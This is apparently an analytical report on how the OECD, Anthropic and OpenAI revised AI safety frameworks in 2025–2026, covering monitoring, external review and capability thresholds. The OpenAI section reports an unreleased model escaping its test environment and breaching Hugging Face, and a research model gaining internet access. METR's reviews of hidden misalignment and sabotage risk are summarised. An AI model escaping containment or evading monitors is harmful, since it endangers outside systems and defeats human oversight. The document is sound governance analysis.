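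The new version came out on 28 May 2026, during a G7 ministerial meeting in Paris.

| | Version 1 (February 2025) | Version 2.0 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 39 mostly open questions | 31 numbered questions, many with boxes to tick |
| Main audience | Developers of advanced AI | Model developers, application developers and deployers |
| Agents | No questions | One question on controls, and items in eight others |
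| Severe risks | A general question on classifying risks | A further question on how the company sets thresholds |
| Data on how people use AI | No question | A question on publishing statistics |
| UN Sustainable Development Goals | Two questions | No mention, but a general question on public benefit |

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 questions, down from 39, but the simplification is smaller than that drop suggests because the framework also has more than 40 lettered follow-ups. The tick boxes should still save time, and organisations can focus on the questions recommended for their role. For example, a company that only deploys other firms' models can skip the question about the sources of training data.

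In question 14, the main one on agents, a company that builds or deploys them has to say which types of control it uses: limits on the tools and resources an agent can reach, human approval or interruption, monitoring, and logs of the agent's actions. It can also tick "Not currently implemented". Elsewhere the OECD asks whether the company assesses the risks of several agents interacting, whether it can withdraw an agent's authority in an emergency, and whether it tells people when a system is acting on their behalf, for instance by making a purchase.

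The OECD defines its terms inconsistently in question 14. In the question, it describes agentic systems as ones that can plan, act or use tools autonomously, which includes a single agent. In the note below, it says that "agentic AI" generally means several agents working together. A firm with one purchasing agent could answer yes under the first definition and no under the second. Japan's ministries put off defining "agentic AI" for a year, possibly to avoid this kind of confusion.

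### The first reports on agents

The OECD received 31 reports on the new form between June and September 2026, compared with 25 in all of 2025 (OECD's *Inside AI risk management*). But Japan's communications ministry counted 57 organisations that had pledged to report, so at least 26 of them had not done so by the end of September. In May the OECD had asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis, though it now says it will include those it receives by 15 January 2027.

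The published list of pledges includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, consultancies such as Capgemini, the Paris transport operator RATP, many small French AI companies and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google, which had committed to version 1, were not on the list, though they could have joined later.

On 1 December, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reported the first results on agents. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy them. Some have a few internal research agents, while others have put agents into thousands of product releases. They use agents for customer service, legal research, healthcare and online marketplaces.

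Twenty of those 26 organisations (77%) report specific ways of identifying the risks of agents, and 16 describe how they deal with agents in their wider risk management. Only eight (31%) describe assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and memory the agent can use and the other systems it connects to. One of the eight is a business with fewer than ten employees, which checks what each tool "could do without human action".

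The 77% and the 31% probably come from different kinds of answer. The questionnaire has a box for agent-specific risk practices, which is easy to tick, so 77% may be too high. It has no box for assessing the whole system. The eight companies were counted only because they chose to describe such an assessment in their own words, so 31% may be too low. The figures are therefore not a precise measure of how many companies have agent-specific practices but don't assess the whole system.

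Selection is a bigger problem, because a company with good controls on its agents has more reason to publish a report than one with none. The 31 organisations are therefore not representative of all companies that use agents, and the true share with good practices is probably lower. Progress since 2025 will also be hard to measure, because both the questions and the respondents have changed.

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff check only that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, not whether its answers are true. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list for giving inaccurate information or acting against its own report, but someone has to discover this first. Publication helps somewhat, since a customer, a journalist or a former employee can compare a company's report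 with what it does. Brookings had called for stronger verification after the first round.

### Whether a questionnaire can do the work of principles

The questionnaire has allowed the OECD to address AI agents at least two years before it would have to report on the Principles again. It can also influence the companies that answer it. Question 14 includes a short list of controls that a small firm may never have considered. If the firm has none of them, it has to say so publicly, and its managers may decide to add some before they submit the report.

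However, the OECD does not say how good a control has to be. Two companies whose agents pay invoices can both tick the box for human oversight, even if one requires a person to approve any payment above €50 and the other only payments above €50,000. A company that reports having no controls has also completed the form properly. The Principles and the code give no guidance on where to set the limit. Singapore's framework for agents is more useful here because it at least explains what makes an action risky.

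Version 2.0 also has a wider scope than the code it is supposed to monitor. The G7 wrote the code for developers of advanced AI, but the OECD now invites reports from organisations that only use AI, such as RATP or a school. The Principles cover these organisations, but only in general terms. The G7 could fix the mismatch by adding a few actions for deployers to the code, which would need the agreement of far fewer governments than changing the Principles.

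The OECD can remove language from the text as easily as it can add it. In version 1, it asked companies about their research on "bias and disinformation" and on fairness. In the corresponding list in version 2.0, it asks about "information integrity" and "data quality and representativeness" instead. The new terms may just be more neutral, and fairness still comes up in other questions. But the change resembles the one the White House ordered at NIST, and the OECD made it without a vote in the Council. The Principles still mention disinformation and harmful bias.

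The questionnaire also cannot change what governments have agreed to do, because it is only for organisations, but it can give governments evidence. If most companies are still not assessing the whole system around an agent after several rounds of reports, the Digital Policy Committee will have a good argument for adding such assessments to the Principles in 2029. The argument would be stronger if the OECD had checked some of the answers by then.

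## Anthropic: a company that revises its own safety policy

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, can change its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as soon as its board agrees, and it doesn't have to tell the public before the day the change takes effect. The OECD, by contrast, needs the agreement of 38 governments to change its AI Principles. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, four of them between April and July 2026.

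The policy covers only catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind. It therefore has the longest record of what a company does when its models approach the limits it set for them.

### The 2023 design

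The first version of the policy used what Anthropic (2026) calls conditional, or if-then, commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, the company had to adopt stricter safeguards. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 for the models of the time and ASL-3 for more capable ones. Some safeguards protected against misuse by customers, and others against theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions.

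Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. For example, if tests show that a new model could significantly help someone with an ordinary science degree to make a known biological weapon, the company has to apply ASL-3 safeguards. It must screen questions and answers for dangerous content, check whether people can get round the screening, and protect the model's weights from theft. If it can't do this, it has to hold the model back.

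Tying the rules to models' abilities rather than to dates was a clever answer to the pacing problem. In September 2023, language models were mostly chat programs, and nobody at Anthropic could know when they would start to write software or operate computers on their own. In principle, the company could leave the text unchanged as its models improved, because a more capable model would move up a level.

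Anthropic defined only the lower levels in detail. It left ASL-4 and above largely blank, expecting to fill in the safeguards once it had a better idea of what such models would be like. The policy was therefore bound to need a major revision when models were close to the undefined levels and the company had a commercial reason to keep their requirements easy to meet.

### Approval by the board, notice on the day

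Under Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive proposes changes together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before its effective date and record the differences in a changelog. The process includes no public draft, comment period or minimum notice.

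The trust has more power over some decisions made under the policy than over changes to the policy itself. If the company decides to proceed with a risky model largely because other developers' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve the report containing this argument. But the board could remove that requirement after consulting the trust, without needing its approval.

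Anthropic keeps good records of its revisions. The changelog covers every version, and the company also posts marked-up copies for most of the smaller revisions. Readers can find even a change to a single footnote, which they could not do when IMDA replaced its file in June 2026.

### Nine versions

| Version | Effective | Days since last version | Apparent trigger | Effect on commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
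| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | | | First set |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | A year of use, including some missed requirements | Loosened several; added a threshold for AI research and new internal reports |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | Planning for models beyond ASL-3 | Added a weapons threshold; clarified others; recorded the end of an earlier promise |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | First use of ASL-3 close at hand | Loosened the security standard |
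| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Thresholds that were hard to measure and safeguards that were hard to achieve alone | Loosened the central commitment; added a roadmap and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Readers' questions | Clarified |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | None given | Tightened outside oversight |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | A closer look at the threat from novel weapons | Redefined a threshold |
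| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Internal discussion and the company's growth | Mixed |

Anthropic does not always say what prompted a revision, so the entries for versions 2.1 and 2.2 are based partly on timing. When the company updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, the page still listed version 3.4 as current (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic (2026) found four lapses when it reviewed the policy's first year before issuing version 2.0. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some tests of autonomy without updating the policy. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it make several attempts. One group of tests had not been designed to show that a model was a safe distance below the threshold, a distance the policy had defined as a sixfold increase in scale.

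The company judged that none of this had put anyone at much risk, which is probably right. In response, it doubled the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter one had led to rushed work, and replaced the sixfold margin with an informal estimate because nobody could yet measure the margin reliably. Both times, Anthropic dealt with a missed requirement by relaxing it. Both decisions are defensible, since a hurried test can be worse than a late one, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether Anthropic made them for good reasons or for its own convenience.

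Anthropic also relaxed a rule on models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In the first version, that ability would have automatically required stronger safeguards. In version 2.0, it led only to further testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought that the ability, at the level it had first considered, required ASL-3.

The changelog for 2.1 shows that Anthropic dropped a more important promise, which was to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, which is easier than writing the next set of tests. It released its first ASL-3 model 52 days later, when the old promise would have required tests for ASL-4. Its policy page describes 2.1 as "minor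 updates" and mentions only the new promise, so readers have to check the changelog to learn that the old one was dropped.

### The security standard, eight days before Claude Opus 4

The ASL-3 security standard specifies which attackers Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing its model weights. Until May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded from this requirement were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees whom a foreign government has recruited or coerced. On 14 May, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

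Version 2.1 of the policy required Anthropic to have defences against an engineer with wide access who knows how to cover his tracks and wants to sell the model weights to a criminal group, with no government involved. Version 2.2 dropped that requirement, along with the one to defend against a less skilled employee who has taken a foreign government's money.

On 22 May, eight days after it narrowed the standard, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. This was the first model for which it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, and so the first that had to meet the standard.

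In the changelog, Anthropic gives a reason for each of the two dangers that ASL-3 was meant to address. For biological and similar weapons, the worry is that large numbers of people will get access to a model without its filters. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats the filters in general, than through theft. It also thought too few employees were capable of theft to change the overall risk. For models that automate AI research, the worry is mostly that a model will sabotage work inside the company, which it can do without being stolen.

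The second reason is sound. The first is weaker, because a company can repair its filters after someone finds a jailbreak, but it can't recall weights that an insider has put on the internet. Even if few people are capable of stealing the weights, the chance of theft may not be small, because the weights are so valuable.

Neither reason depends on anything that happened in May 2025. Anthropic could have made both arguments in October 2024, when it set out which attackers the standard covered. The obvious suspicion is that it changed the rule because it could not comply in time. A more innocent explanation is that it noticed the standard was too demanding only when it was about to apply it, which is when people read a standard most closely. The date fits both explanations equally well. Anthropic did not say in the changelog whether it could have met the old standard on 22 May, which would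 settle the matter.

### Version 3.0 splits the policy in two

By early 2026 Anthropic was close to another threshold, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Crossing it would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own aims. On 10 February, two weeks before it replaced the whole policy, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had done so and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

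Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The table shows the main difference between the two at each threshold, as the policy stood in July 2026.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Show that individuals and small teams do not become much more dangerous |
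| A model can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend such safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers | Show that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to get round the safeguards or steal the weights |
| A model with access to sensitive systems could carry out serious sabotage | Report on its abilities, its behaviour and the company's monitoring | Show that models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
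| AI can replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up progress | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and improve its testing | Show that neither leading states nor malicious employees can use the models to cause a catastrophe |

The gap is narrow in the first row, where Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons. It is very wide in the last row, on highly automated research, where Anthropic promises projects, records and tests but does not promise that these will be enough. Anthropic left malicious insiders out of ASL-3 in May 2025. The last row includes them, even a company's own chief executive, but only as a threat the industry should guard against.

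Anthropic still makes three promises that depend on what its competitors do. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument for safety. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. And if one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, without necessarily delaying anything.

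Neither of Anthropic's two promises to delay applies when several companies are close together and some of them are careless. That situation is fairly likely, and Anthropic gives it as the reason for the rewrite. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises do not cover, which leaves the decision with its executives.

Anthropic also took on two new disclosure duties. One is to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. These are public targets rather than commitments, and the company grades its own progress. One goal, set in February 2026 for 1 January 2027, was to find ways round its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders who earn rewards for this through its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system, compared it with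 the bounties it ran from April to September, and completed the goal on 6 October. A new roadmap followed on 19 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the new roadmap sets a date for proposals on the speed of AI development and commits the company to explain why if it decides not to publish them.

Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the company's models, the ways they could cause a catastrophe, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. An outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a highly capable model (one past the threshold for automated AI research) and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusion. Otherwise the company decides whether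 to have one, unless the trust asks for it.

### What the company thought had gone wrong

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic credits the old policy with some achievements. To meet ASL-3, its staff developed better filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and some governments have since required such frameworks by law.

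Anthropic had expected that a model crossing one of its thresholds would be a clear event, which it could use to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing these tests does not show that a novice could make a weapon in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, so the evidence for a policy revision can go out of date before the revision is written.

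Anthropic had also counted on governments to help with the highest levels of security. RAND says that meeting a standard designed to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible", and thinks companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Anthropic saw little sign of such help from a federal government more interested in competitiveness. It could have written the ASL-4 and ASL-5 requirements around safeguards it knew it could manage, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

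Its main argument, though, is that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". The argument is reasonable, but every other leading developer could make it too, and if they all did, none would stop first.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, writes that he expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments". In his view, though, one fault of the old policy was that it sounded firmer than it was. It was easy to think that Anthropic had bound itself irrevocably, when it had always been able to revise the text and had even warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

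GovAI broadly agrees that candour is an improvement, and would rather a company were honest about its constraints than kept promises on paper that it would not follow. It also values the roadmap and the Risk Reports, but notes that both still rely largely on the company's own reporting. It worries most that other developers will use 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

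Anthropic's own theory of influence gives some support to this worry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how the company tries to start a "Race to the Top". Dario Amodei, its chief executive, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says that those companies soon become more interested in it. If rivals follow Anthropic's practices this closely, they will also have noticed what it gave up.

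### Four small revisions in 134 days

The versions since February have mostly adjusted the new procedures. In version 3.1, after questions from readers, Anthropic clarified what it meant by a dramatic acceleration of AI progress and stated explicitly that it could pause development even when the policy did not require it. In version 3.2, it gave the trust regular briefings, the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and the final say over who conducts it.

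The effect of version 3.3 is harder to classify. It redefined the threshold for novel weapons, which now applies when a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The nearest equivalent in version 2.1 applied when a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Replacing an expert seems like a higher bar than helping a team, although the two thresholds also concern different attackers.

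The most technical change in 3.4 concerns the threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Now suppose that progress without AI tools would have slowed to threefold a year, and that the tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate, because they fit two years of threefold progress (3 × 3) into one, but the company is advancing no faster than before. Under 3.4 this does not count. Progress must be twice as fast as expected without AI's help and also twice the fastest sustained rate that the company saw before AI contributed much. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture a runaway acceleration,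 whereas a steady trend may simply continue. But the same threshold determines when outside review becomes compulsory and when two of the promises about competitors apply. A model could therefore do a large share of the company's research without triggering the review or either promise.

Version 3.4 also reduced the number of people guaranteed an unredacted Risk Report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. The company said it was growing and needed to restrict access to some secrets more tightly. But the policy now requires it to disclose every redaction in the public report, which it was already doing. The new version also allows up to 30 days between the date a report covers and its publication, and lets several outside reviewers divide a report among them.

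### METR's review of the August Risk Report

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has done most of the outside checking. It started before version 3.0 by reviewing a practice report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the first full report, from February 2026, did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) later published an updated review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to amend the public text.

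The second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, is 186 pages long. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also highlights Anthropic's admission that its weapons filters had an eleven-month gap it had not noticed earlier.

On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment of Anthropic's misalignment estimate, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July was low. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or training.

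The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave. METR's agreement relies on the models' limited ability, an argument that gets weaker with every new model. Anthropic anticipates this in its policy, which allows a safety case to "rely heavily on capability limitations" at first, but the company expects more evidence later.

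METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples withheld from the public version made METR think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without METR, readers would not have known that the public report gave too favourable a view.

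The review was a limited test of outside checking. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal version of the Risk Report, so they were assessing Anthropic's account of its models rather than the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and METR changed only minor points in response to the company's comments. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing publication of such a critical review, although a reviewer who needs permission to publish may soften its criticism without being asked.

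Access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Two weeks later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy.

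In October, METR's reviewers saw one document and could publish everything they wrote about it. They saw far more in November, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The reviewers therefore had to ask readers to take much of what they reported on trust.

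Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. The policy sets looser rules for reviewers than financial auditors would face. It bars reviewers who are related to, live with or are romantically involved with anyone at Anthropic, but not those who are friends with employees.

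Cotra (2026) raises a more basic doubt in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Auditors check a company's figures against accepted methods, but there are no accepted methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. If that is right, even a fully independent METR could offer only an informed opinion. The October review is still useful because it gives readers reasons to be less confident than Anthropic was, but it can't certify that the company is safe.

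### Whether a policy binds if its author can rewrite it

Anthropic wrote the policy, judges whether its models have crossed the thresholds, and can change the text. Promises matter most when they become hard to keep, but Anthropic gave up its promise to prepare the next level's tests shortly before it would have needed them, and it narrowed the security standard shortly before it had to meet it. The company was open about the timing of version 3.0, saying that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that the policy describes what Anthropic is willing to do anyway, and that this will still be true after each revision.

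Karnofsky answers that the company always reserved the right to revise its policy. That is true, and it explains why Anthropic broke no rule, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to rely on the next version.

Anthropic's policy affected what the company did before the company revised it. Anthropic built the ASL-3 filters because the policy required them, and it has applied safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. A product manager who wanted to launch a week earlier could not ignore the requirement. To remove it, the company needed a board vote, a published text and some explanation. The policy therefore binds staff quite firmly, which matters because a good deal of carelessness happens at their level, but it hardly binds the board.

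Being able to revise the policy also has some value for safety. If nobody could change it, it would still contain a test schedule that led to rushed work and a margin that nobody could measure. The difficulty is allowing such repairs without also letting the company remove every rule it finds inconvenient.

A notice period would help. Anthropic could let clarifications and stricter rules take effect at once, but publish any loosening 30 days before it takes effect and not apply it to a model already in final testing. In May 2025 it would have had to release Claude Opus 4 under the old security standard, delay it, or admit publicly that it could not comply. Outsiders would have learned more from any of these than they did from an amended footnote. The board could later abolish the notice period, but it would have to do so in public, and its only obvious purpose would be to loosen rules without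 notice.

Recent events complicate the sceptic's case. On 30 November 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei presents the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. Anthropic was thus willing to take a costly step even though its policy had dropped most of its firm requirements to stop. But it acted on its executives' judgment, as version 3.1 had made clear it could, and the policy sets no conditions for ending such a pause.

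## OpenAI: new safety rules after incidents

OpenAI announced most of its 2026 safety rules in blog posts within weeks of an incident. Its main policy, the Preparedness Framework, first appeared in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's, and the company seems to have revised it only once, in April 2025. Both companies call for stricter safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold. Anthropic publishes its changes as numbered versions of its policy, while OpenAI's current rules are spread across the 2025 text and at least four later posts.

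### The framework before 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for scoring each model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. For example, a model would score high if it could help someone who had taken an introductory biology course make a known weapon. OpenAI would then have to bring the score down to medium before release by adding safeguards, such as training the model to refuse such requests.

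The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), came 484 days later and changed most of this.

| | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Categories with thresholds | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High and Critical |
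| Condition for release | A score of medium or below with safeguards in place | For a High model, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Condition for further development | A score of high or below with safeguards in place | For a Critical model, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside testing where OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible |
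| Emergency drills | At least once a year | No longer a priority |

OpenAI had come to see its scoring method as flawed. It repeated the same tests after adding safeguards, so a model that had learned to refuse dangerous questions could get a low risk score even if a determined user could get round the refusals. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, staff list the ways a model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, and the evidence that it works. This is a better method, but requiring safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" risk is a vague standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, objected that OpenAI had specified no level of assurance, so the framework did not commit it to much. The critique also noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a Critical model.

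The most publicised change was the removal of persuasion from the risks OpenAI tracks. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, led with the company no longer seeing mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means killing or seriously injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would deal with persuasion by limiting political campaigning and investigating misuse.

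The removal follows from the criteria, since large numbers of misleading posts usually do harm gradually. But OpenAI wrote the criteria in the same revision, and in 2023 it had warned that a highly persuasive model could "dramatically affect elections". In May 2026, OpenAI brought harmful manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how the company meets Californian and European rules. It called its approach exploratory and set no thresholds.

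OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons, and models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, into a new group of "research categories". It studies these risks but has not set High and Critical thresholds for them.

Version 2 raised some of the remaining thresholds and lowered others. In 2023, a model counted as critical if it let anyone make a known biological weapon. Version 2 reserves that level for models that enable new and highly dangerous agents, or that can run the whole process of making a weapon without human help. For cybersecurity, OpenAI made the top level easier to reach. In 2023, a model could qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects", which perhaps no model will ever do. Version 2 requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems". This change seemed minor in 2025 but became very important sixteen months later.

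Version 2's change log has twelve entries. It lists the end of regular emergency drills but leaves out that independent audits became optional and that OpenAI dropped its promise to repeat its tests whenever a model's effective computing power more than doubled. OpenAI calls the entries "key changes", so it did not claim the list was complete, but many readers would have counted the change to audits as key. The table of changes from Singapore's IMDA had similar gaps.

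### If a rival releases a dangerous model

Version 2 also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. For example, if a competitor released an unfiltered model that could attack well-protected networks, OpenAI argues that the world would already face much of the danger and that safeguards on its own model could do less to reduce it. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that such a release had happened. It could then adjust its safeguards only if it said so publicly, did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remained more protective than the competitor.

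Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* presented the clause as a sign of growing competitive pressure, an interpretation that is hard to dispute. The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than its competitor is easy to meet if the competitor has almost no safeguards. The condition on overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI decides whether it has met it. The requirement to make a public announcement is the most useful because it is the only one that outsiders can easily verify.

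OpenAI can also change the framework itself more easily than Anthropic can change its policy. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, then the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The board can reverse the decision but does not have to approve it first. In the beta, OpenAI made a dedicated Preparedness team responsible for maintaining the framework and sending the board a monthly report. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company disbanded this team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

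### August 2026

In December 2025, Coulton (2025) reported that OpenAI was planning as though new models could reach the High level of cyber capability. On 7 August 2026, the company told Axios that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model, and that it was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)).

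The other trigger was an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced its response to both events on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

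OpenAI also introduced stricter isolation for risky work and a new monitoring system. Software monitors a model's internal activity as it works and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI requires the system when it trains or tests its more capable models with tools, and whenever anyone uses Astra with tools.

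OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face because it underestimated what the model could do (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored models use to produce output. Constantin's phrase for this, "a fifth of the machine", overstates it because much of a developer's computing goes to other work, but the recurring cost is still substantial. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

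Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and denied that it was simply reacting to the breach. The denial is partly fair, since Astra's test results would have called for stricter security anyway. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

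On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The post linked to the April 2025 framework, which OpenAI had said it expected to update before any model reached Critical. It had not done so, and the framework still required it to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

Whether OpenAI followed this rule is debatable, because some Astra training continued in August. OpenAI could answer that Astra had not yet definitely crossed the threshold and that its August post had specified the safeguards. But in the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. On that basis, the halt should have applied from 7 August, at least until the new requirements were ready. The framework does not define the Critical standard, so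 outsiders cannot settle the question by reading it.

### A second pause and a shelved model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, reports that the company paused training of its most capable models for a second time, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Unlike the August pause, this one also covered evaluations of those models.

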